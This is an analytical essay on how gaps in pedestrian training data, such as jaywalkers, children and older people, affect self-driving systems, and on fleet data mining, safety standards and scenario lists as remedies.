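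The researchers split IDD-PeD into 70% for training and 30% for testing, which implies that the models had already been trained on Indian streets before they were tested. The lower scores suggest that these streets are harder to predict, or that 5,000 pedestrians are too few to learn from. The scores don't show how a model trained only on orderly streets would do on disorderly ones.

Missing crosswalks did not consistently lower scores within IDD-PeD either. PCPA scored 0.72 in places without signals or crosswalks and 0.66 in places with them. I3D, a general video model, scored 0.64 and 0.48 respectively, and a third predictor did about equally well in both. People in IDD-PeD appear more often where there are no signals or crosswalks, so PCPA and I3D may have done better there because they had more such examples to train on.

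The pattern reversed for predicting a person's path. The researchers measured the average squared error, in pixels, over the next 1.5 seconds. SGNet, the most accurate of the four path predictors, had an error of 281 in places with signals or crosswalks and 329 in places without. Its error rose much more when the person and the vehicle were reacting to each other, from 227 to 581.

SGNet's overall error was 310 on IDD-PeD and 88 on PIE, but some of that difference is probably due to camera motion. The car in PIE was often standing still, whereas the median speed in IDD-PeD was 30 km/h, and a moving camera shifts everyone's position in the image.

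A better test of missing data keeps the test set the same and changes the training set. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, did this by training eleven predictors on PIE and testing them on JAAD, and the other way round. All eleven did considerably worse than when trained and tested on the same dataset. Some did worse than random guesses that matched the share of people who cross. The predictors designed for pedestrians also lost most of their advantage over general video models.

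This is good evidence that a model's training data limit where it works. The change between datasets was not extreme, since both show fairly orderly streets. But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of any one behaviour, because PIE and JAAD also differ in lighting, how large people appear in the image and how often something hides them.

Gesnouin and colleagues also found that broader data can help even when it is unrelated to traffic. They trained one copy of I3D from scratch and another that had already been trained on a large collection of sports videos. The second copy's probabilities matched real outcomes more closely on all the test sets.

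Examples from crosswalks may also be a poor substitute for examples of jaywalking. In JAAD, most people look at the approaching car before they cross. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing to Cross*, found that after looking, people were less likely to cross if there was no designated crossing. Where there was no signal, they mostly crossed once the driver had slowed or stopped. The few who crossed without looking all did so away from designated crossings, when the car was more than six seconds away. So a model that learned what a glance at the car means from crosswalk examples could misjudge the same glance in the middle of a block.

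In *JaywalkerVR*, Mukoya, Weng and colleagues (2024) come closest to directly testing the effect of missing jaywalkers. They used virtual reality to record people interacting with simulated vehicles, including in situations too dangerous to stage on a road, and added the recordings to models' training data. The average distance between predicted and actual positions fell by 10.7%, and the collision rate fell by 4.9%. These improvements suggest that missing examples had caused some of the error, unless the same amount of ordinary data would have helped as much.

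### Children and older people

Xu and Wang compared path-prediction errors across age groups. They ran SGNet and two versions of another predictor, BiTraP, on JAAD, PIE and TITAN. Each model observed a person for half a second and then predicted the next 1.5 seconds. The average squared error of BiTraP's simpler version was 23% higher for children than for adults on JAAD, 25% higher on TITAN and 217% higher on PIE. SGNet's error on PIE was 254% higher for children and 42% higher for people aged 65 or over.

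The large average errors for children on PIE come from very few people, since the whole dataset contains about 17 children and the test portion has fewer. A few of the errors from the simpler version of BiTraP on PIE approach 100,000 squared pixels while most are far smaller, so one or two bad predictions can multiply the average for a small group. Xu and Wang also used a statistical test that compares ranks, which reduces the effect of extreme values, and often found no significant difference between children and adults on PIE and TITAN.

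The evidence for older people looks firmer. The rank test showed a significant difference between older people and other adults for all three models on both PIE and TITAN, with p-values below $10^{-15}$ for the simpler BiTraP. Those p-values are probably too small, because the test assumes independent samples and Xu and Wang cut each recording into tracks that overlapped by half. On JAAD, all three models predicted older people's paths better than those of other adults. Xu and Wang retrained the models using only people with age labels, got the same result, and attributed it mostly to noise.

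They assume that a shortage of examples contributes to the higher errors, but they don't demonstrate it, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the models. Children may also be harder to predict however many examples a model has, because they change direction more suddenly. This explanation works less well for older people, who walk more slowly on average. Their slower pace should make their positions easier to predict over 1.5 seconds, so the higher errors on PIE and TITAN hint that the models had learned the pace of younger adults. Training the same models on equal numbers of examples from each age group would be a more direct test.

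### What Cruise knew about children

Commercial developers train largely on their own recordings, so an audit of public datasets can't show what those recordings lack. Outsiders rarely see a company's own assessment. One exception is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, whose internal documents about children were reported by The Intercept in November 2023. The month before, California had withdrawn Cruise's permit to run robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

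In the documents, quoted by Gizmodo, Cruise wrote that it had "low exposure to small VRUs" (vulnerable road users, here children), so there were "very few events to estimate risk from". It also wrote that it lacked a precise classifier for children and needed one to "display additional caution around children". In the meantime, according to The Intercept, Cruise relied on human workers to identify children whom the software had not recognised.

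Low exposure makes a risk hard to measure even when no collision has occurred. If vehicles meet $n$ children without hitting any, the true collision rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Three hundred safe encounters therefore can't rule out a collision in every hundred encounters. Cruise tried to make up for limited exposure with simulations and closed-course tests. One simulation-based assessment concluded that the company could not rule out that its vehicle "might have struck the child".

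In a test drive, a Cruise vehicle detected a toddler-sized dummy and steered to avoid it, but hit it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Because the vehicle had already detected the dummy, more labelled images of children might not have prevented the impact. A system that recognised the dummy as a child might have slowed down or left more room, but only if engineers had also designed it to treat children differently.

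Cruise denied that its vehicles had trouble detecting children. In Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023), Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser distinguished detection from classification and said, "We were always detecting children and pedestrians." Moser said that the reported problems came from tests and simulations rather than public roads, and that Cruise had already fixed them. In the dummy test, the vehicle was travelling faster than Cruise allowed on any road. The company also said that its vehicles did better than a human benchmark in tests of avoiding collisions with children.

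The distinction is real, as the Tempe crash showed, but it only partly resolves the concerns in the documents. Cruise treated children as a special category because they behave less predictably, and it warned in one safety assessment that its vehicles "may not exercise additional care around children". If the software classified a child as an adult, it would predict the child's movements as though they were an adult's.

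The Intercept reported that the documents attributed the problem to inadequate software and testing. That diagnosis is somewhat credible because it came from people who could see the data, but it isn't experimental evidence, and nothing published shows how much a larger set of examples would have helped. By late November, NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, was investigating whether Cruise vehicles drove cautiously enough around pedestrians in the roadway, and it asked the company for more information about the vehicles' behaviour there. Cruise told reporters that it could not share its internal data on the relevant training and tests.

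## The case for recording more driving and searching it

Cruise had little data on children because its vehicles had rarely encountered any. The most direct way to fix that kind of shortage is to drive more. Companies with large fleets argue that it is also the best way, because people on real roads do things that nobody would think to invent.

Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, makes this case for Tesla, whose AI team Elluswamy leads. Tesla's recordings of rare events come partly from customers who were driving manually when something strange happened in front of them. Elluswamy argues that "you can't stage this that easily" because it would mean reproducing the surroundings and the speed of every vehicle. In one example from the talk, a car ahead loses control, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 m/s² before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back into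 its lane. Elluswamy credits this to training on many rare cases, though a single chosen clip can't show how often the system brakes this early.

According to Tesla's *The Future of Transport*, its fleet of over six million vehicles "collectively experiences a lifetime of driving scenarios in 10 minutes". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving every day. The two figures are consistent. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, or 30,000 hours every ten minutes, and a person who drives an hour a day for 60 years spends about 22,000 hours at the wheel. At 500 years of driving a day, the fleet would encounter a once-in-a-million-hours event about four times a day.

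But Tesla keeps very little of what its vehicles encounter. Elluswamy says the fleet produces more data than the company could ever store. Under Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, vehicles collect video clips for training only in limited scenarios, and only if the owner has opted in. Tesla describes its training data as equivalent to over 100 years of driving, an amount the fleet drives in roughly five hours. The value of a large fleet therefore depends heavily on how well the vehicles select what to keep.

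### From a trigger on the vehicle to a retrained model

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent that Tesla filed in 2019, describes one way to choose which images to collect. Engineers pick something the driving network handles badly, such as tunnel exits, and gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples to train a small classifier called a trigger. The trigger takes its input from an inner layer of the network already running in the vehicle, rather than from the camera image, so it needs little extra computing power. Tesla can send it to vehicles wirelessly without changing the driving software, and a trigger for cobblestone roads could start collecting images within minutes.

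On the road, the trigger gives each scene a score. The vehicle keeps the data if the score passes a threshold and other conditions hold. For example, engineers can limit a vehicle to one recording every 30 minutes, or request only moments when an automated driving feature has just disengaged. The vehicle then uploads the recording with details such as its location, speed and steering angle. Reviewers label the recordings, and engineers retrain the network on them and send the new version back to the fleet.

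*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes Tesla using this loop. Engineers noticed that the system's boxes around partly hidden stop signs flickered. They used images they already had to train a model to find such signs, sent it to the fleet, and received tens of thousands of new examples. The same method could turn a few hundred recordings of jaywalkers into tens of thousands, but it can't supply the first few hundred, because the model has to be trained on them.

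Other triggers don't need examples. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla had developed more than 200 triggers for improving its object detection. Some responded when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, gave inconsistent results. Tesla also ran a new network in "shadow mode", which means it ran in customers' cars without controlling them. The company compared the new network's output with that of the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and repeated the cycle of collecting and retraining seven times.

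The last step is to test the retrained network. New mileage is a poor test because most of it is uneventful, so Tesla also replays old failures. Elluswamy shows one in which the car passed rather close to a pedestrian. In a simulated replay, a newer network starts to move aside as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car. Such a replay is a good check that an old problem has not returned, but it is weaker evidence that the network can handle other pedestrians, especially if engineers used the same failure to guide its training.

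### Searching recorded driving

Companies can also search the recordings they already have. The simplest method is to apply rules to the paths of tracked objects. A post by Uber (2020) describes a search of 312 miles of driving over 26 hours in a neighbourhood of 1.7 square miles. Uber counted a crossing when a pedestrian entered a driving lane and then left it on a different side of the street. The search found 2,404 crossings, or nearly eight per mile. Uber measured details of each, such as the person's speed and how far they walked on a crosswalk. It could have used these measurements to identify jaywalkers, although the post doesn't give a count.

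Uber also asked how many crossings were enough. For the average walking speed, 1.39 metres per second, the margin of error had fallen to just over 0.02 after about 1,000 crossings, and the other 1,404 barely improved it. But a sample that gives a precise average can still miss unusual behaviour. If one crossing in a thousand involves a particular behaviour, a sample of 2,404 crossings has about a 9% chance of including no example of it. Uber also acknowledged that its sample contained no crossings at night or at weekends, and Elaine Herzberg was crossing on a Sunday night.

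Language models can now write rules of this kind. *SMc2f* (2026) describes a public challenge in which entrants build software to find the moments that match a written description. The challenge uses 1,000 recordings from six US cities, each 15 seconds long. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) presents an entry that writes a short program from the description, runs it on real recordings, and repairs it if the results look wrong. The entry also includes checks by a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, because some descriptions depend on visual details that tracks don't record. A separate step cleans up the tracks, which can have missing detections or switch from one person to another.

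Another method is to search for moments when a model's prediction was wrong. A recording shows what happened next, so nobody has to label the outcome by hand. Suppose a model gives a person at the kerb a probability $p = 0.001$ of crossing. The penalty is $-\log(1-p)$, about 0.001, if the person stays put, and $-\log p$, about 6.9, if they cross, which is nearly 7,000 times as large. A search for large penalties would find this crossing even if nobody had thought of jaywalking. Elluswamy lists this method among those Tesla uses, and it seems the most promising way to find the first example of an unfamiliar behaviour.

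They will also turn up many examples that are merely hard to see, such as a distant figure in heavy rain. This is a common problem in active learning, in which developers use the current model's uncertainty or errors to choose what to label next. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning from In-the-Wild* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how rare a situation is from how badly a particular model handles it. The paper is about robots that travel among pedestrians, but it describes an earlier method, Rare Example Mining (2022), that makes a related distinction. That method treats an example as rare if few others resemble it in a network's internal representation, and filters out those that are difficult only because the sensors had a poor view.

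Similarity search starts from an example or a description instead of an error. Mozley, in *How to Unlock Insights and Enable Discovery within Petabytes of Autonomous Driving*, a talk at QCon London in April 2025, explains how it works at Wayve, a British self-driving company. A large pretrained model converts each frame or short clip into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Scenes with similar content get similar embeddings. A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

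$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Some models also convert text into the same kind of embedding, so an engineer can type "a person falling off a bicycle" and retrieve the closest clips. Nobody has to label falls or train a detector for them, though an engineer still has to think of the query. Applied Intuition's *AI for Mining Massive Autonomy Datasets*, which promotes the company's own search tool, gives "pedestrians jaywalking" as a sample query. Searching by single frames may work poorly for that query, because a frame can show a person in the road without showing whether they are crossing. Embeddings of short videos can capture the movement.

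Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has automated this step with a tool called Meteor. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives an example in which Meteor examines a missed pedestrian and proposes that the detector relies too much on seeing a head, torso and legs. It then writes queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the detector on the scenes they retrieve. If the errors there are significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the scenes to the training data. This helps separate a real weakness from a single odd frame or a wrong label. But Meteor starts from the model's failures on its training set, so it can only start where the model's output disagrees with an existing label. If nobody has labelled a jaywalker as crossing, failing to predict the crossing would not count as an error.

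### What two large searches kept

Waymo used both rules and text search to build WOD-E2E, its public collection of rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this method on 6,391,012 miles of driving. The automated criteria kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of those, or roughly 2,070 miles (0.03% of the total).

The criteria for pedestrians covered people crossing in poor visibility, people whose unexpected behaviour forced the vehicle to take emergency action, and people doing unsafe things because the vehicle was autonomous. A jaywalker whom the vehicle saw early and slowed down for might not meet any of these criteria, so the 0.03% is not an estimate of how often people jaywalk.

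It isn't a full count of rare situations either. The reviewers' 30% acceptance rate measures how many of the selected miles were useful, but not how many useful miles the software discarded. If one in every 3,000 discarded miles contained a rare situation, the search missed about 2,100 such miles, slightly more than it found. To check, people would have to watch a large random sample of the discarded footage, which Xu and colleagues don't report doing.

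Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on a vision-language model in *nuReasoning*. They started with recordings that engineers at the self-driving company Motional had already filtered, and cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the front-camera video of each clip from 1 (ordinary driving) to 10 (extremely rare and dangerous). Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them as rare and significant. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, of which 81% scored 5 or 6 and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10.

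Gemini's instructions were to focus on what the recording vehicle did, so an unusual person or object counted only if it made the vehicle brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise behave differently. This rule filters out a lot of irrelevant footage, such as a strangely dressed person on the pavement. Taken literally, it would also give a low score to a clip in which the vehicle should have reacted to a jaywalker but didn't. Gemini might still have caught the most serious cases, because the highest scores are for imminent collisions.

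### How much the extra data help

Simply adding more driving may help very slowly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from the observation that a model's average error tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data:

$$\text{error} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and they put $\alpha$ at 0.1 or less for large networks. With $\alpha = 0.1$, doubling the data cuts the error by only 7%. Cutting it from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, which they consider the kind of improvement safe driving needs, would take $10^{40}$ times as much data.

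They argue that the improvement is so slow partly because rare situations contribute almost nothing to the average error that training reduces.

The $10^{40}$ figure extends a rough trend far beyond any existing data, and average error is not the same as a crash rate, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The calculation also assumes that new recordings contain the same mix of situations as the old ones, and searching changes that mix. It therefore supports searching recordings, not collecting fewer of them. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, and its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient".

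Once developers have found rare scenes, they can give them more weight in training. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving model whose developers used another model to score scenes for rarity, then sampled the rare ones more often for training.

There is some evidence that searching improves results. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) reports a large improvement in detecting rare kinds of object when a vision-language model was used to choose 20% of the training data, compared with choosing at random. This tests the search fairly directly, but for unfamiliar objects rather than unfamiliar behaviour.

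The gain in WOD-E2E was small. Xu and colleagues scored planned paths by how closely they matched paths that human raters approved, on a scale up to 10. Training a model on the selected driving raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it views from several cameras then raised the score by another 0.08. Xu and colleagues don't give a margin of error, and the training set had only 2,037 clips, so the result is weak evidence of what a company could achieve with far more clips.

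Huang, Liu and colleagues found a larger difference. They trained one planner on NAVSIM, a dataset of mostly ordinary driving, and another with the same design on nuReasoning, a dataset of rare scenes. On nuReasoning's test, the NAVSIM planner scored 52.6 out of 100 and the nuReasoning planner scored 65.0. Adding written explanations of each scene to the training raised the nuReasoning planner's score to 73.1. But on NAVSIM's test, this version scored 72.7, against 82.0 for the planner trained on NAVSIM. Training only on rare scenes seems to have made it worse at ordinary driving.

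The researchers acknowledge that differences between the datasets, such as their sensors, may explain some of both gaps. A better test of the search would compare the selected clips with the same number of random clips from Motional's recordings. Other road users in the nuReasoning test repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does, so the scores can't show whether a pedestrian would have had to jump out of the way.

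### When the search has the same blind spots as the vehicle

The main objection to this approach is that a search can miss the same people that the driving system misses. In Mozley's example, a cyclist falls off her bike directly in front of the car. Once she is on the ground, one model labels her "road furniture" and another loses the box around her. A search for pedestrians or cyclists in danger would skip this clip, which the developers badly need.

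Uber's rule for crossings would have missed Herzberg too, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian and she never reached the other side of the street. WOD-E2E's rules likewise rely on labels from automatic detection and tracking. Tesla's triggers have a milder version of the problem, because they can't recover anything the driving network has discarded before the layer they read.

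Supporters of recording reply that lidar can track a solid object without knowing what it is. Uber's lidar detected Herzberg about five seconds before impact, and a search for anything that moved across several lanes could have found her if it joined up the tracking history that the driving software kept dropping. They add that a search has more time than a moving vehicle, so it can identify a person from a later, closer view and then follow them back to when they were hard to recognise. But Tesla and Wayve build their systems to work without lidar, so they need other checks.

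Human takeovers can help identify which recordings to keep. If a driver brakes for a person the software has not detected, the recording is worth keeping regardless of the software's output. This works only if the driver notices the person in time, which the operator in Tempe did not. A near miss that neither the driver nor the software detected might leave no sign in the recording that anything had gone wrong.

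Text queries depend less on the vehicle's detector because a separate model, trained on a much wider range of images, does the searching. In Mozley's example, ChatGPT correctly described the cyclist swerving into traffic cones and falling in front of the car. Such models have gaps too, as SAM3's failures on unfamiliar emergency vehicles suggest. But they are unlikely to miss exactly the same things as the detector, so combining several search methods should find more than any one of them alone.

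### Staging what the fleet never meets

Some behaviour is so rare or dangerous that even a large fleet may record almost none of it. Developers can then stage it on a closed course with actors or dummies and record it with the vehicle's sensors. They know where the actor or dummy is at every moment, so the labels can be very accurate, and they can repeat a road crossing with small changes in speed or timing. If they use a dummy, they can also record a collision. Developers can also arrange to film real vehicles, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin, Texas.

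Elluswamy's objection to staging applies mostly to complicated scenes with several moving vehicles. One person stepping into the road halfway along a block is much easier to arrange, but making that person behave naturally is harder. A dummy on a motorised platform doesn't hesitate or look at the driver, and an actor knows the car is supposed to stop. Mukoya and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *JaywalkerVR* by letting people react to virtual cars that could not hurt them.

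Staged recordings can also teach a model new shortcuts. If every jaywalker in the training data is the same dummy on the same test track, the model may learn to recognise the dummy or the track rather than jaywalking. Varying the clothing, lighting and location would help, but each change adds to the cost. Developers can also stage only behaviour they have already thought of, so they still need real recordings to find the rest.

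## The case for listing behaviours in advance

Safety engineers argue that, before a vehicle drives, developers should list the behaviours it could encounter, then check the training data and tests against that list. A developer who waits for a fleet to record a behaviour may get the first recording from a crash. The engineers argue that nobody should have to learn about foreseeable behaviour this way, and jaywalking was foreseeable.

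Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is a leading advocate of such lists. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) offers one as a starting point for a public master list. It classes mid-block crossing and speeding as "common human rule-breaking", and "defiant jaywalking" and attacks on the vehicle as abnormal behaviour. Another entry covers people who can't follow the rules, such as children and impaired adults. Elaine Herzberg's crossing in Tempe would have matched two of these entries. Uber already knew that people jaywalk when she was killed, although the list came out ten months later.

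By listing behaviours in advance, a team can check which ones are missing from its recordings, whereas a search of the recordings can only return what they contain. If the list includes a child crossing mid-block at night and the dataset has no example, the team knows about the gap before any vehicle encounters that situation. A regulator can also read the list, whereas few outsiders see a company's recordings.

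### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation, as Czarnecki (2026) explains in *Systematizing the Unusual*. The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For a known hazardous scenario, developers improve the design or restrict where the vehicle drives, then test again. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, through analysis and road testing, and treat the ones they find the same way. The aim is to make both hazardous groups as small as possible.

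A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that sets off the hazardous response. *PCICF* repeats an example from the standard, in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data. The triggering condition is the person's speed.

In Tempe, the mid-block crossing was a known scenario, and the triggering condition was probably the bicycle that Herzberg was pushing. A list that included mid-block crossings would have given Uber a reason to test them at full speed. A test with a dummy pushing a bicycle might well have exposed the rule that made the software drop her tracking history, which the list alone would not have revealed.

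According to *PCICF*, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers whether training and test datasets are diverse and sufficient, for example in pedestrians' size, age and pose. Developers still have to write most of the list of behaviours themselves because, as Czarnecki notes, ISO 21448 gives a limited set of example hazards and no systematic method for finding others.

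European Union law is more specific. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets a minimum list of traffic scenarios. On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. These requirements apply with or without a crosswalk, and an example table includes "Crossing road – outside crosswalk". Manufacturers must also generate scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the minimum list leaves out, and document their method.

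The numerical limits are rather low. Herzberg was walking at nearly 6 km/h and the vehicle was travelling at about 71 km/h, so her crossing exceeded both. The average walking speed in Uber's recorded crossings was 5 km/h, so many ordinary pedestrians would also exceed the walking-speed limit. Manufacturers still can't ignore faster pedestrians, because the regulation lets a vehicle switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this improves safety. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for automated valet parking, including objects that cross the vehicle's path, but left the general rules on pedestrians in place.

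The United Nations relies less on fixed scenarios. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their vehicles after deployment. They must also present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough (a "safety case"). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts depended more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests. This seems to give manufacturers more freedom to write their own lists and leave authorities the harder job of judging them.

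### How engineers build a list

Engineers often start by describing the road in layers. A common scheme has six: the road and its markings, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as road works, movable objects, weather and light, and digital information such as messages to vehicles. For a pedestrian crossing the road, a team using these layers would ask whether there is a crosswalk, whether a parked van hides the pedestrian, and whether it is dark. An ontology adds defined terms and the relationships between them, such as that a child is a kind of pedestrian and a crosswalk is part of a road.

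Engineers then use guide words to think of ways each element could depart from normal. Chemical engineers developed an early version of this method, which pairs words such as "more", "late" and "none" with each part of an industrial process. Czarnecki's method, GOBI, pairs a longer set of words with the elements of a road ontology. For a pedestrian crossing the road, "sudden" suggests someone who darts out, "impaired" someone who is drunk, and "obscured" someone who steps out from behind a van. "Out of context" might suggest a person on foot on a motorway. Experts discard the combinations that make no sense.

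Czarnecki's catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, along with 893 videos and 344 images. About 100 of the conditions came from the first pass with guide words, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped generate candidates. Czarnecki found the rest by searching for and analysing real recordings, mostly from the United States and Canada. The exact share found each way depends on how finely the catalogue divides hazards, but the counts suggest that even a systematic attempt to imagine hazards misses many that appear in ordinary dashcam footage.

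Crash records are another source. Petersson (2026) used them to identify features of crashes in which a pedestrian crosses straight in front of a car, so that emergency braking tests could include those features. Petersson cautions that the data may not be representative. Crash records also omit behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

Taxonomies of corner cases group situations by what makes them hard for the driving system to detect, rather than by what happens on the road. A team can use them as a reminder to include unusual sequences of movement as well as unusual objects.

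### A worked example

Suppose a team describes each crossing by six properties:

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Place | Crosswalk with a signal, crosswalk without one, unmarked corner, mid-block |
| Manner | Walks, runs, stops partway, pushes a bicycle |
| Age | Child, adult, older adult |
| Visibility | In clear view, hidden until the last moment |
| Light | Day, night |
| Vehicle speed | 20, 30, 50 or 70 km/h |

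The number of possible crossings is

$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 768.$$

Testing every combination of the six properties on a track would be slow and expensive. Software testers often handle this problem by covering every pair of values instead, on the assumption that most faults depend on only one or two properties. The six properties give 148 pairs of values, such as "child" with "night". Each test covers 15 of these pairs, because six properties can be paired in 15 ways.

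At least 16 tests are necessary, because place and manner alone form 16 pairs and each test can include only one of them. Sixteen are also enough:

| Test | Place | Manner | Age | Visibility | Light | km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal | Walks | Child | Clear | Day | 20 |
| 2 | Signal | Runs | Adult | Hidden | Night | 30 |
| 3 | Signal | Stops | Adult | Clear | Night | 50 |
| 4 | Signal | Bicycle | Older | Hidden | Day | 70 |
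| 5 | No signal | Walks | Older | Clear | Night | 30 |
| 6 | No signal | Runs | Adult | Hidden | Day | 20 |
| 7 | No signal | Stops | Adult | Clear | Day | 70 |
| 8 | No signal | Bicycle | Child | Hidden | Night | 50 |
| 9 | Corner | Walks | Adult | Hidden | Day | 50 |
| 10 | Corner | Runs | Child | Clear | Night | 70 |
| 11 | Corner | Stops | Older | Hidden | Night | 20 |
| 12 | Corner | Bicycle | Adult | Clear | Day | 30 |
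| 13 | Mid-block | Walks | Adult | Hidden | Night | 70 |
| 14 | Mid-block | Runs | Older | Clear | Day | 50 |
| 15 | Mid-block | Stops | Child | Hidden | Day | 30 |
| 16 | Mid-block | Bicycle | Adult | Clear | Night | 20 |

Test 16 differs from Herzberg's crossing only in the vehicle's speed. It is also the only test in which someone pushes a bicycle across mid-block, and Uber's faulty software could have passed it. Uber's system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. At the test's 20 km/h, the vehicle would have been 6.7 metres away at that point, and it needed only about 5.5 metres to stop under Uber's braking limits.

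Covering every combination of three values would guarantee a test with a bicycle, mid-block, at 70 km/h. The minimum number of tests for this is $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$. Whether covering pairs or triples is adequate depends on how strongly the properties affect one another. Guo and colleagues list age, vehicle speed, distance and social norms among the factors that may affect pedestrian behaviour, and describe their interaction as an open question.

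### Comparing the list with a dataset

The same grid can expose gaps in training data. Kalatian and Farooq counted 517 crossings in PIE, the Toronto dataset, so at least 251 of the 768 cells are empty, even if no two crossings were alike. PIE has 47 mid-block crossings for the 192 cells that cover them, so at least 145 of those cells are empty. The real numbers are surely higher, because most crossings fall into a few common cells. Children make up 0.9% of PIE's pedestrians, so if they cross mid-block as often as everyone else, we would expect about 0.4 children among the 47. A team that found none would know to record, stage or simulate children crossing mid-block next.

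This comparison requires a label for every property. *PCICF* describes software that does part of the labelling automatically. The software detects and tracks the people in a video and keeps only those who cross the view from one side to the other. It then measures how much they overlap with each of six regions in front of the vehicle. A formula called a space-filling curve combines the six measurements into one number, and similar positions tend to get similar numbers. Plotted over the whole crossing, these numbers form a barcode-like pattern of stripes.

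The software compares this barcode with those of 104 simulated crossings. Eight of these show up to three people crossing from one side. The other 96 combine groups from both sides, with six different delays between them. The researchers tested the method on 158 sequences from PIE. For people crossing alone, it chose the right pattern in 85% of left-to-right crossings and 80% of right-to-left ones. Distant pedestrians caused most of the errors, and in one case the detector counted a person printed on the side of a tram. The method did worse on the eight sequences in which people crossed from both sides. In six of them, even the best match had a similarity of 35% or less.

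The 104 patterns differ in the number of people, their direction and their timing. They don't include whether there was a crosswalk, so a team would need a map or another detector to find the jaywalkers. The software could also miss someone like Herzberg, as Uber's rule for finding crossings would have. The researchers suggest that the method might one day run in the vehicle, where a crossing that matches none of the patterns could signal an unfamiliar situation.

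### SMIRK: a list for one kind of road

PCICF's simulated crossings extend a dataset made for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) kept the system's operational design domain (ODD) very small so that they could write a complete safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

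With so few conditions, the researchers could specify the data in detail. They required images of pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, at all speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and from all angles. They also linked each data requirement to the safety requirement it supports. For people crossing from the left, they simulated every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, for a total of 280 scenarios. AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* lists another 280 from the right and 56 in which the person moves along the road. Repeating these 616 scenarios with eight human figures gives 4,928. The ODD includes no crosswalks, so every crossing in the data is jaywalking in the broad sense.

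The safety case draws on 34 documents, datasets and test results. A reviewer can trace the claim that SMIRK brakes for pedestrians back to the images behind it, which would be much harder with a fleet's recordings. The requirements allow the recognition component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. They also limit how often it can miss the same person in consecutive images, since a single missed image matters much less than five in a row. AI Sweden describes the safety case as proof that the component met its safety goals. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

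The simulator also limits how varied the list is. The researchers chose the pedestrians from its catalogue of figures rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics. The eight figures are six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. None of them uses a wheelchair or pushes a bicycle, and the requirements exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road.

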